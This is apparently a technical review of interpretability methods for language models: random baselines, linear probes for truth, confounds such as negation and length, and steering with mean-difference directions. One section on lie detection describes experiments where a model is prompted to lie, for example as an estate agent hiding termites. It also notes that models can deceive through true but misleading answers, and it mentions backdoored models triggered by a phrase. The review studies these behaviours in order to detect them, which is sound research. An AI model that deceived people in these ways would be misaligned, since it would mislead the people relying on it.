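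In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for interpreting neural networks have similar problems and recommends testing them on networks with random weights.

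Its simplest demonstration uses 300 sentences from film reviews and a randomly initialised version of BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and, at every layer, correlated the principal components of these averages with sentiment. Some of the many correlations had p < 0.05, as expected by chance, and correcting for the number of tests would leave none of them significant. A probe also classified sentiment better than chance.

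A random network can preserve useful information from its input, which is a harder problem that correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve. For example, a sentence containing "wonderful" is probably positive, and the word still affects the activations after passing through random layers. The researchers therefore compared probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 random versions of it, using the same p-value formula as for shuffled labels.

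On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes at every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. The gap grew in later layers. In a second experiment, with 500 sentences and part-of-speech labels, probes did significantly better on the trained model than on the random networks only in the middle layers.

In the third experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. They randomised only the later layers and kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers scored higher than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference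 was about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores.

If a probe does equally well on a random network, its accuracy isn't evidence that training created a representation of the concept. The probe may still be detecting real information, and the trained model may even use it, so the comparison with a dead fish suggests a broader conclusion than these experiments support. The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT's training added nothing, because a nonsignificant difference can still be real. Both models are small by current standards, so larger models may well show bigger differences.

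*The Dead Salmons* suggests other comparisons, including models from early in training and models in which only one block of layers has random weights. It also suggests rotating all activations at random, but this is of little use for testing the accuracy of a linear direction, because the mean difference rotates with the activations and gives every example the same score as before. The same is true of a ridge probe without standardisation.

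According to the paper, random baselines are a low bar, because a result can beat all of them and still be one of many explanations that fit equally well. More precise measurements don't necessarily narrow the choice. When several explanations fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them. In the example at the start of this section, these would include directions up to 149° apart.

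### Random directions and unlabelled methods

Another comparison keeps the network and the labels but replaces the learned vector with random ones. It shows how unusual it is for a direction to classify the data well. Let S again be the squared distance between the class means and T the total variance within a class. If the scores are roughly normal and the variance is spread over many dimensions, random directions with the better of their two signs have an average accuracy of about

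½ + arctan(½√(S/T))/π, with the angle in radians.

For T/S = 20, an average random direction is 53.5% accurate, and the best of 1,000 would reach about 65%. If subtracting the two activations in each contrast pair lowers T/S to 1, even an average random direction is 65% accurate. Random directions used as a baseline for CCS should be tested with the same pairs, centring and choice between the two labellings as CCS.

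Shuffled labels are less useful for CCS because it trains without labels, so shuffling them leaves the vector unchanged and tests only the final scoring. To test the training itself, a researcher can match each "Yes" activation with the "No" activation of a random other question, run CCS on these false pairs, and score the result on the real ones. If accuracy barely changes, the consistency loss contributed little. Untrained networks also work as a comparison for CCS without any changes, but a control task based on random labels doesn't, because CCS can't learn them.

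All of these comparisons except the false pairs also work for the mean difference, and they take little compute because each run only requires new averages. A researcher can also test the vector's length without training a classifier. For T/S = 20 and 20 examples per class, the mean difference has an average squared length of about 2S with shuffled labels and 3S with the real labels. The permutation test then shows whether a vector as long as the real one could easily have arisen by chance.

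## Transfer to new data and confounding features

Cross-validation can't reveal a confound that is present throughout a dataset, because the held-out part contains it too. In the plain city statements, for example, a probe that detects matching names gets the same score as a probe that detects truth. To distinguish the two probes, a researcher needs data in which the confound has a different relationship to the label.

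Which confounds come to light depends on what changes:

| Change | Can expose a probe that relies on | Usually leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| New topic | Particular names or subjects | Association between words |
| New template | Length, punctuation, word order | Association between words |
| Negation | Association, probable text | Common belief |
| New language | Particular words and tokens | Association, common belief |

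Low accuracy on new data doesn't prove that a probe relied on a confound. All the scores may have shifted relative to the threshold without changing order, in which case AUROC, which depends only on their order, would stay high. The model's activations may also not encode the correct answers. Training another probe directly on the new data, as Marks and Tegmark did for each of their test sets, shows how well a linear probe could do there.

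### The transfer experiments of 2023

Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements about city locations (1,496 statements), Spanish–English translations (354), and whether one number is larger (1,980) or smaller (1,980) than another. They negated the city and translation statements by adding "not", and joined city statements with "and" or "or". They also used three sets of messier statements from other sources, the largest with 31,960. They trained each probe on one dataset, or on two combined, and tested it on all the others.

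In the first version of their paper, which used the original LLaMA-13B, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was nearly opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements. The directions for city statements and their negations were roughly perpendicular. Probes trained on only one kind of statement did poorly on its opposite. But probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, which have a different topic and template.

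When trained on city statements and their negations together, the mean difference averaged 86% accuracy over the test sets, CCS 84% and logistic regression 73%. The mean difference's 13-point lead over logistic regression did not persist in the larger LLaMA-2 models used in the later version.

Marks and Tegmark centred each test set on its own mean, so these accuracies don't account for the difficulty of finding a threshold for new data. They note that many training sets didn't determine which threshold would work on other data.

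True statements are often more probable as text than false ones, so a supposed truth direction might represent probability instead. To test this, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely" from text generated by LLaMA-13B. Each text ended in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable, according to the model. Probes trained to tell these two kinds of text apart did better than chance at classifying statements about cities as true or false. They generally did poorly on other datasets, especially those where probability and truth were unrelated or negatively correlated.

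It is easy to find false statements that LLaMA-13B rates as more probable than true ones. Its top prediction after "China is not a country in" is "Asia", which makes the sentence false. It also assigns a higher probability to "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four". The transfer results are therefore good evidence that the probes detected more than probable text. They can't separate truth from common belief, because the simple statements were chosen to be uncontroversial, so the two coincide in all of them.

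### Negation failures and an explanation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier methods: CCS and a small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell trained to detect false statements from activations. According to their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, the tests used LLaMA 30b. The network was trained only on affirmative statements and failed on statements containing "not". CCS had similar problems. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the network had learned a feature that correlates with truth in its training data but not in other data. They also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

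Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that the activations contain a general truth direction, but that training on affirmative statements mixes it with another one. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let k be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate each activation as

**a** = **m** + t**v** + tk**u**,

where **m** is the average activation for that topic and kind of statement, **v** is the general truth direction and **u** is a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation. The product tk is simply the truth value of the statement without "not":

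| Statement | t | tk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | **v** + **u** |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −**v** − **u** |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | −**v** + **u** |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | **v** − **u** |

**u** could represent whether the city and country match, like the second eigenvector that Schouten and Bloem found for similar statements. The mean difference is 2(**v** + **u**) for affirmative statements and 2(**v** − **u**) for negated ones. Averaging the two gives 2**v**, because the confound **u** has opposite signs and cancels.

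The cancellation depends on the proportions. If 75% of the statements are affirmative, and half the statements of each kind are true, the mean difference is 2**v** + **u**. Some of **u** also remains if matching names affect the activation less in negated statements than in affirmative ones. A feature that has the same relation to truth in both kinds of statement, such as common belief, doesn't cancel at all.

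CCS removes **u** in another way when each contrast pair is a statement and its negation, as in these experiments. The names match in both statements or in neither, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels tk**u**.

The same model accounts for the puzzling angles between directions. If **u** and **v** are perpendicular, with lengths U and V, the cosine between the affirmative and negated mean differences is

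(V² − U²)/(V² + U²).

This is close to −1 when **u** is much longer than **v**, 0 when the two lengths are equal, and close to 1 when **v** is much longer than **u**. The city directions in LLaMA-2-13B pass through these three cases in order from early to late layers. A right angle between them therefore doesn't mean that the model has unrelated truth directions for affirmative and negated statements.

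Bürger and colleagues estimated **u** and **v** by least squares from affirmative and negated statements on six topics, mostly in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They held out one topic at a time for testing. Scores along **v** had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Scores along **u** had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones.

They also looked for further truth directions. For each dataset, they averaged the centred activations of true and false statements separately, then computed the principal components of these averages. Two components explained more than 60% of the variance between the averages and nearly coincided with **v** and **u** (cosines of 0.98 and 0.97). Adding German translations or statements containing "and" or "or" didn't produce a third large component. But up to 40% of the variance remained unexplained, and some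 of it may come from features that indicate truth only within one topic.

### Four probes in eight models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute poor transfer to the language model rather than the training data. They compared a linear support vector machine, the mean difference, logistic regression and a nonlinear neural network on the six topics from *Truth is Universal*. They trained each probe on affirmative statements about one topic and tested it on their negations.

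| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the four probes hardly differed. Bao and colleagues conclude that the failures come from inconsistent representations in weaker models and that simple probes are good enough.

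Their criterion for success is weak, because any AUROC above 0.5 counts. In the model with **u** and **v**, a mean difference from affirmative statements gives each negated statement a score of

2t(**v** + **u**)·(**v** − **u**) = 2t(V² − U²),

apart from a constant. True negations thus score higher than false ones whenever **v** is longer than **u**, even if only slightly. The result suggests that the general direction becomes stronger relative to **u** in more capable models. It doesn't show that **u** has disappeared, or that a probe trained without negations would be accurate on them. Combining statements with their negations is still the safer choice.

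All four probes passed the same test on statements joined with "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, after training on affirmative and negated single statements. They did better with "and" than with "or" on three topics. As a check that the probes weren't creating the direction themselves, Bao and colleagues trained them on statements about animals in a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROC was 0.50 for logistic regression and the support vector machine, 0.52 for the nonlinear network and 0.58 for the mean difference. All four reached 1.0 with the trained weights. (With about 50 test statements, 0.58 is within the range expected by chance.)

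The researchers then tested the same probes on question answering. For MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions, they took 50 questions from each of 57 subjects and paired each question with the correct answer and a wrong one. For TriviaQA, they sampled 20 answers per question from the model. The support vector machine did best in both classification and calibration. Calibration measures how well a probe's probabilities match the observed frequencies. The support vector machine was the only probe whose scores they rescaled with Platt scaling, so its better calibration may come from the rescaling rather than from a better direction.

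Probes trained on simple statements had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU. These statements may give a better estimate of the direction than exam questions, many of which the model can't answer. The probes also did about as well when three of the five worked examples in the prompt had wrong answers. Their scores seem to depend on the last answer rather than the whole prompt.

The practical benefit was moderate. The support vector machine accepted 80.3% of the sampled TriviaQA answers, and 64.1% of these were correct, compared with 55.3% of all sampled answers. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones.

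### Lies and misleading answers

A classifier trained on simple factual statements may not detect lies in conversation. Bürger and colleagues tested this with role-playing prompts in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct played, for example, an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. Each of the 26 scenarios had one version with an incentive to lie and one without, and the model wrote four answers to each version. Bürger sorted the 208 answers by hand, and the team kept the 49 clear lies and the 55 clearly truthful answers.

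Besides the usual methods, they tested a classifier of their own, TTPD. It computes one score along **v** and another along a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, then applies logistic regression to the two scores. They trained every method on simple statements only. The accuracies, with standard deviations over repeated training samples, were:

| Method | Simple statements on unseen topics | Role-played answers |
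|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% ± 0.2 | 93.8% ± 1.5 |
| Mean difference | 92.2% ± 0.4 | 90.5% ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% ± 0.7 | 79% ± 8 |
| CCS | 84.8% ± 6.4 | 73% ± 12 |

Logistic regression was the most accurate method on new topics, but it was much less accurate than the mean difference when the kind of text also changed. This is consistent with its weights cancelling nuisance features specific to simple statements. A researcher who chose a method by its accuracy on new topics would have picked the less accurate one for detecting lies.

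TTPD beats the mean difference by only three or four answers out of 104, too few to rank the two methods. The standard deviations also leave out the uncertainty from having so few test answers, several of them to the same prompt. If nearly all lies came from prompts with an incentive to lie, a probe could separate lies from truthful answers by detecting the incentive. A stricter test would compare lies and truthful answers to the same prompt.

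Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. An estate agent who knows a house has termites could say that the last inspection found nothing, and that might be true. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) studied such misleading answers in three open models and found that some reliably deceive without saying anything false. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because truth and honesty are different concepts. Training a probe on deception directly would require examples of deception, and recognising them involves assumptions about a model's beliefs and goals. For instance, a model trained to misbehave after a trigger phrase may have learned only to react to the phrase, without any intent to deceive.

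### A reproducible direction for sentence length

Sentence length is a simpler confound that can produce a very stable direction. The clearest example is AfroLlama's Yoruba "sentiment" direction in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. Its agreement between halves of the topics used to choose the layer was 0.943, but its absolute cosine with a direction for length was 0.997.

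To compute the length direction, the researchers averaged the two activations in each pair, so that the effects of pleased and annoyed wording would largely cancel. They then subtracted the mean for pairs below the median word count from the mean for pairs above it.

The overlap may come partly from averaging the activations over all tokens, including special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text. If one such token has a much larger activation than the rest, its contribution to the average is twice as large in a 10-token message as in a 20-token one. Even a small difference in average length between pleased and annoyed messages could then dominate the mean difference.

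To avoid such cases, the researchers accepted only layers where the overlap with the length direction was below 0.15. No layer qualified here. With a limit of 0.20, they would have selected layer 32, where the agreement on the evaluation topics was only 0.385. Limits between 0.10 and 0.25 led to the same layer in 16 of the 24 combinations of model, language and activation type, but the result depended on the limit in the other eight. A paper should therefore report the limit along with the agreement.

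### Measuring and balancing a confound

The length check works for any feature that a researcher can record. The researcher forms groups that differ in the suspected confound but not in the concept, computes their mean difference, and compares it with the concept direction. A high cosine similarity suggests that the confound affects the concept scores, but a low one doesn't rule this out. If activations vary strongly along the confound's direction, even a small component of the concept direction along it can have a large effect on the scores. A useful second check is the correlation between the activations' scores along the two directions.

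A dataset with all four combinations of concept and confound allows a better test. Bertolazzi and colleagues use valid and invalid syllogisms, each with either a plausible or an implausible conclusion. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B judged validity about 35 percentage points more accurately when validity and plausibility agreed than when they conflicted. This gap measures how much plausibility affects the model's judgments. A probe that detects only validity should have a gap near zero.

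The four groups also give a balanced direction, through the same averaging that would remove plausibility from the validity vector. Suppose 80 of 100 true statements are long and 20 of 100 false ones are. The ordinary mean difference then contains the effect of truth plus 0.6 times the effect of length. Computing the true-false difference separately for long and short statements, then averaging the two, removes the length effect, but the sampling error is as large as it would ordinarily be with 64 examples per class instead of 100.

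For a confound with many possible values, such as the exact number of words, a researcher can use least squares to predict each activation from both the label and the confound. The label's coefficients then form a direction adjusted for the confound, if the confound's effect is linear. Bürger and colleagues separated **v** from **u** in this way. If the confound follows the label perfectly, as matching names do in affirmative city statements, the regression can't separate the two, and only new data will help.

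It is also worth training a classifier on surface features alone, such as length, individual words, punctuation, template and source. It should use the same folds as the probe and include combinations of features, which the baseline for conflicting instructions in an earlier section left out. Suppose this classifier is 80% accurate and the probe 85%. If the probe is right on only 40% of the examples that the classifier gets wrong, and on 96% of the others, it probably relies on much the same features. (Mislabelled examples could cause a similar pattern, so it helps to read some of the errors.)

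### Removing a direction and fitting again

If a direction passes these tests, a researcher can check whether it is the only one by removing the component along it from every activation and training a new probe on what remains. If the new probe predicts the label, the remaining activations still contain information about it.

*LEACE* proves that deleting the mean difference of a sample removes all linear information about the labels from that sample, whatever the labels are. A new probe trained after the deletion therefore needs new examples. These will usually retain some linear information about the labels, because the deleted direction was only an estimate.

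For example, suppose activations within each class vary equally in all directions with a standard deviation of 1, and the class means are 6 apart, so the true direction classifies 99.9% of examples correctly. If the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.97 with the true one, deleting it leaves the class means about 1.5 apart. The best new probe would still be 77% accurate, even though the concept has only one direction. With a cosine of 0.99, its accuracy would be 66%.

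Bürger and colleagues removed the components along both **u** and **v** from their training activations and fitted a new direction. This direction still separated true from false city statements, but when they fitted it to affirmative and negated city statements, it failed on other topics. They conclude that each topic may have its own features that correlate with truth, which is also a reason to train on equal numbers of statements from several topics.

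Marks and Tegmark seem to have found the opposite, since almost no linear information about truth remained after they removed a dataset's top few principal components. But those components came from the dataset itself and could include features specific to its topic, whereas Bürger and colleagues removed only the two directions they estimated across topics.

Testing the refitted probe on both the original topic and a new one helps to interpret what remains:

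| Refitted probe works on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither topic | No other linear feature strong enough to detect with this sample |
| The original topic only | A feature specific to that topic |
| Both topics | Error in the deleted direction, or another general feature |

More data can help separate the two explanations in the last row. If the remaining accuracy comes from estimation error, it should fall towards chance as the deleted direction becomes more precise. If it levels off well above chance, there is probably another feature, which could be a second copy of the same information or a feature needed only for some kinds of statement. When Bürger and colleagues added statements joined with "and" to the refit, the new direction worked on "and" and "or" statements about other topics. So **u** and **v** do not contain everything the activations encode about truth, but this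 doesn't refute the claim that **v** is a general truth direction.

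## Whether the model uses the direction

A direction can separate true from false statements in every dataset a researcher tries and still not affect the model's answers. To test whether it does, the researcher changes the activations along the direction while the model runs and measures how the output changes.

### Adding and removing

To add a direction **w** of length one, the researcher replaces an activation **a** with **a** + α**w**, where α is the strength, and lets the later layers continue from there. To remove it, the researcher gives every activation the same score along **w** by replacing **a** with

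**a** − (**w**·(**a** − **m**))**w**,

where **m** is the average activation over true and false statements. For example, with **w** = (0.6, 0.8) and an average score of 3.2, (4, 3) becomes (3.04, 1.72) and (4, −1) becomes (4.96, 0.28). Both now score 3.2. Setting every score to zero instead would also shift the average activation, which combines removal with steering.

Adding **w** tests whether the direction can change the output, and removing it tests whether the model's ordinary answers depend on it. If a model uses a truth direction to judge statements, removing that direction should make its judgments worse but leave unrelated abilities mostly intact. Removal at one layer may have no effect if another direction contains the same information, or if later layers recompute that information from other tokens. The test is therefore worth repeating with the direction removed at all later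 layers and tokens.

Let **g** be the gradient of the output measure, such as the log-odds of "TRUE" against "FALSE", with respect to the activation. For small changes, adding α**w** changes the output by about α(**g**·**w**), and removing **w** changes it by about −(**w**·(**a** − **m**))(**g**·**w**). Both estimates are zero if **w** is at right angles to **g**. For a given α, the direction that increases the output most is **g**, which may have little to do with truth. For example, a direction that makes "TRUE" more likely after any statement would change the answers.

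A direction can pass both tests when the model doesn't use the concept at all. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but the later layers ignore it. The later layers would answer "TRUE" if the second coordinate were positive, but it is always 0, so the model's ordinary answers don't depend on whether a statement is true. The direction (0.71, 0.71) still classifies every statement correctly, and adding it produces the answer "TRUE". Removing it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which can also change the output.

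Replacing the entire activation of a false statement with that of a true one would show this, because the output wouldn't change. Steering with the mean difference, (2, 0), wouldn't change the output either.

### Random directions and side effects

A strong enough push in any direction can change a model's answers, so researchers need to compare the concept direction with random ones. Sadeghi and Becker made this comparison with 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about films, books, places and people. The models could answer "I don't know". For each question, the researchers collected the model's most likely answer and five random samples. They computed the mean difference between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one.

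They added this "unknown" direction and counted how many wrong answers became "I don't know". An error was uncertain if at most two of the five samples repeated it, and confident if at least four did. The table gives the increase in percentage points:

| Model | Uncertain errors, mean difference | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 44 | 7 | 5 |
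| Qwen | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma | 18 | 1 | 2 |

Pushing along the mean difference clearly had a larger effect than a random push. But the model already said "I don't know" to most questions in the positive class, so the direction may represent the upcoming answer rather than a lack of knowledge.

The random direction also prevented a false conclusion. On questions where the first answer was wrong but a sample was right, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the answers in the three models, which might suggest that it helped them retrieve facts. The random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. (There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model.)

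Removing a random direction is a fair comparison to removing the concept direction only if the activations vary about as much along both. If they vary less along the random direction, removing it changes the activations less, and the concept direction will look more important than it is.

Pushes of equal length can also disturb a model by different amounts. Typical activations have a length of about 10 in the LLaMA model, 40 in the Qwen model and 40,000 in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a‖**a**‖**w**, where the number a sets the push as a fraction of the activation's length ‖**a**‖. They then compare directions at the same side effect, which they measure on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. For each sentence, they compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without and with the push:

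KL = Σ p₀(v) log(p₀(v)/p₁(v)),

summed over all possible next tokens v. It is zero if the push changes nothing. If it changes a choice between two equally likely tokens from 50/50 to 53/47, the divergence is about 0.0018 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

The test inputs should also be new. A direction estimated from statements about cities may include features specific to those statements, which could affect the model's answers to them but not to others. As with probes, the final measurement needs inputs that were not used to choose the layer or strength.

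### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark ran an early test of this kind on LLaMA-2. They estimated directions from one set of statements, such as those about cities, and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. Each prompt gave two of these statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and then a third for the model to label. They added the direction to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false and subtracted it if it was true, in the layers where their earlier swapping experiments had affected the answer.

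They measured D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. Let D₊ and D₋ be its values for true and false statements without steering, and D₋* its value for false statements with the direction added. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is

(D₋* − D₋)/(D₊ − D₋).

An NIE of 0 means steering had no effect. An NIE of 1 means steering made the model label false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. For example, if D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.59 for false ones with steering, the NIE is 1.19/1.4 = 0.85. When steering is used to make the model label true statements "FALSE", the same formula applies with the two classes swapped.

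After training on city statements and their negations, the results were:

| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

The three probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the mean difference had by far the largest effect. The gaps were smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, and they almost disappeared when the aim was to make the model treat true statements as false.

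Part of the gap at 13B may come from unequal strengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it raised the average false statement's score on the corresponding probe to that of the average true statement. The mean difference already has the required length. For a probe at an angle φ to the mean difference, the scaled vector is cos φ times as long, and its component along the mean difference is cos²φ times as long. At 60°, the vector is half as long and moves the activation only a quarter as far along the mean difference. If only this component mattered and its effect were proportional to its length, an angle of 51° would fully explain logistic regression's 0.33 against the mean difference's 0.85. The experiment therefore shows that the probe's direction is less effective at the strength its own scores imply, but not whether it would be less effective at equal strength or with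 equal side effects.

In another case, a more accurate probe had less effect on the model's answers. In the 13B model, the mean difference from "larger than" statements had NIEs of 0.71 and 0.79. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probe more accurate on the Spanish statements but lowered the NIEs to 0.26 and 0.53, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

### An effect without the concept

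Probes trained on the "likely" dataset of probable and improbable text were poor at classifying truth. But in the 13B model, the dataset's mean-difference direction had a normalized indirect effect (NIE) of 0.70 for making the model treat false statements as true, more than twice that of the logistic truth probe, and 0.54 for the reverse.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth in the Spanish statements has a correlation of 0.95 with the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns them. A direction for probable text might therefore cause the later layers to process a false translation as a correct one. Or it might change the answer without affecting any representation of truth. The NIE is the same in both cases.

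An effect on the output therefore shows that the later layers respond to a direction, but not which concept it represents. To tell probability from truth, a researcher could repeat the test on negated translations, where the correlation between the two is −0.89. Adding a truth direction should still make the model more likely to label a statement true. Adding a direction for probable text should make it more likely to label the statement false, if the model treats probable text there as a sign of falsehood.

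### Where probing and steering work best

Sadeghi and Becker avoid the problem of unequal strengths by comparing directions at strengths that produce the same amount of side effect. They use the λ family of directions, which runs from the discriminant to the mean difference, and express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. At λ = τ, the formula gives equal weight to the estimated covariance and to a covariance with the same total variance spread equally across all directions.

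They tested thirteen values of λ and the mean difference itself. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-probability of a true answer relative to the most probable false one, on TruthfulQA questions they hadn't used to estimate the direction. For sentiment, they gave the model the beginning of a new review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured how much steering changed the log-odds of positive against negative words.

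For each model and concept, the researchers set a side-effect budget equal to the KL divergence that the mean difference produces when the push is 10% of the activation's length, or 1% in Gemma. The budgets range from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats. They measured each direction's effect at six strengths and interpolated to estimate it at the budget. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, which gives directions closer to the mean difference than λ = τ, where probing worked best.

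For truthfulness, the best probe steered 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference, and no direction in the family steered clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered 27–56% better on new reviews.

This exception largely depended on the texts. The probe had read up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with the same kind of text for both. For truthfulness, this meant dropping an instruction from the steering prompt. The table gives the steering effect at λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's:

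| Concept and model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% |

With matched texts, the advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment vanished in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The 130% figure for truthfulness in Gemma is mostly due to the mean difference becoming less effective without the instruction, when its effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. In all six cases, the best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was, so this result is more robust than any of the percentages.

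The pattern also held at other layers. Sadeghi and Becker tested ten depths in three models for two concepts, 60 combinations in all. For each, they found the range of directions that worked about as well as the best one for probing, and did the same for steering. The steering range lay further towards the mean difference in 59 combinations, though it overlapped with the probing range in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference had no useful effect. The 60 combinations share three models and two datasets, so they are far from independent.

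Most of the pattern follows if only the component along the mean difference affects the output. A direction's effect relative to that of the mean difference is then the cosine between the two, multiplied by how much harder one can push along that direction within the budget. At the discriminant end, one can push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which doesn't make up for the low cosines. Predictions from this formula correlated with the measured effects at 0.91–1.00 across the family.

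The formula underestimated the effects in Gemma because Gemma's mean difference has a large component that neither helps distinguish true statements from false ones nor contributes to steering. This mean difference is almost useless as a truth probe, with an AUROC of 0.60, but adding it to the activations still steers the model.

Reading and steering directions also transfer differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between pairs of models on unrelated text, without concept labels. They transferred steering vectors with the map from the source model to the target, and probes with the transpose of the reverse map, because displacements and weights change differently when the coordinates change. The probes kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC, and the mean differences kept 44–93% of its steering effect. These percentages are only roughly comparable,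 since AUROC can stay near 1 despite a sizeable loss of separation. The probe kept more than the mean difference in eleven of twelve comparisons by these percentages, and in nine on a scale that corrects for this problem.

### Comparisons of steering methods

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) also proves a theorem in favour of the mean difference. For a set of paired positive and negative activations, the mean difference is the vector **v** that minimises the average of ‖**a**₊ − **a**₋ − **v**‖², the squared distance left between each pair after **v** is added to the negative activation. This follows from the fact that the mean minimises squared error. The theorem does not establish whether a smaller distance makes the output more like the desired one.

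Im and Li also tested the methods on seven behaviours of a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters, including refusing requests and seeking wealth. They used two-option questions and chose each method's strength using separate validation data. On average across the behaviours, the model chose the target answer 75% of the time with the mean difference, 57% with a trained classifier's direction and 53% with the top principal component of the pair differences.

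These gaps probably overstate the advantage of the mean difference, because all methods used the same multipliers, from 0.5 to 3, on vectors of different lengths. The principal component had length one, and the classifier's vector was as long as the standard deviation of the activations along it. The best multiplier for either may have been outside that range.

Steering can also make a behaviour more frequent while making the rest of the answer worse. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on open-ended instructions with hundreds of concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer with a 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The researchers chose the steering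 strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. Representation-based methods such as the mean difference were best at detecting concepts. A vector trained for both tasks at once was competitive with prompting and fine-tuning at steering. The ranking matters for controlling a model, but it isn't evidence about whether the model uses a direction, because a prompt can change many features besides the one a vector tests.

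### Predicting which vectors will fail

Steering can work on average and still fail on many inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2025 master's thesis published as a paper in 2026, tested steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-option questions. Steering moved the model towards the unwanted answer on about a third of all test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and a vector with no consistent effect would be expected to produce 50%.

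Two properties of the training activations predicted how well a vector would work. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference. If two pairs have differences of (3, 4) and (3, −4), the mean is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.6 with it. The second components cancel, so the mean has length 3 although each difference has length 5. In the most steerable datasets, individual differences were typically about twice as long as their mean, and in the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long. If all differences in a dataset had the same length, the average cosines would be about 0.5 and less than 0.25, respectively.

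The other predictor is how well the two classes separate along the mean difference, measured as the gap between their average scores divided by the standard deviation within a class. In datasets with higher values, steering had a larger average effect, and there were fewer questions where it had the opposite of the intended effect. The two predictors were correlated, so they are not independent evidence. Both take little computation and can be calculated before any steering.

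The thesis also found separation along the discriminant and logistic directions in datasets that were hard to steer. This is little evidence that the model encodes the behaviour in a way the mean difference misses, because the separation was measured on the same data used to fit those directions. With 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, such separation is almost guaranteed.

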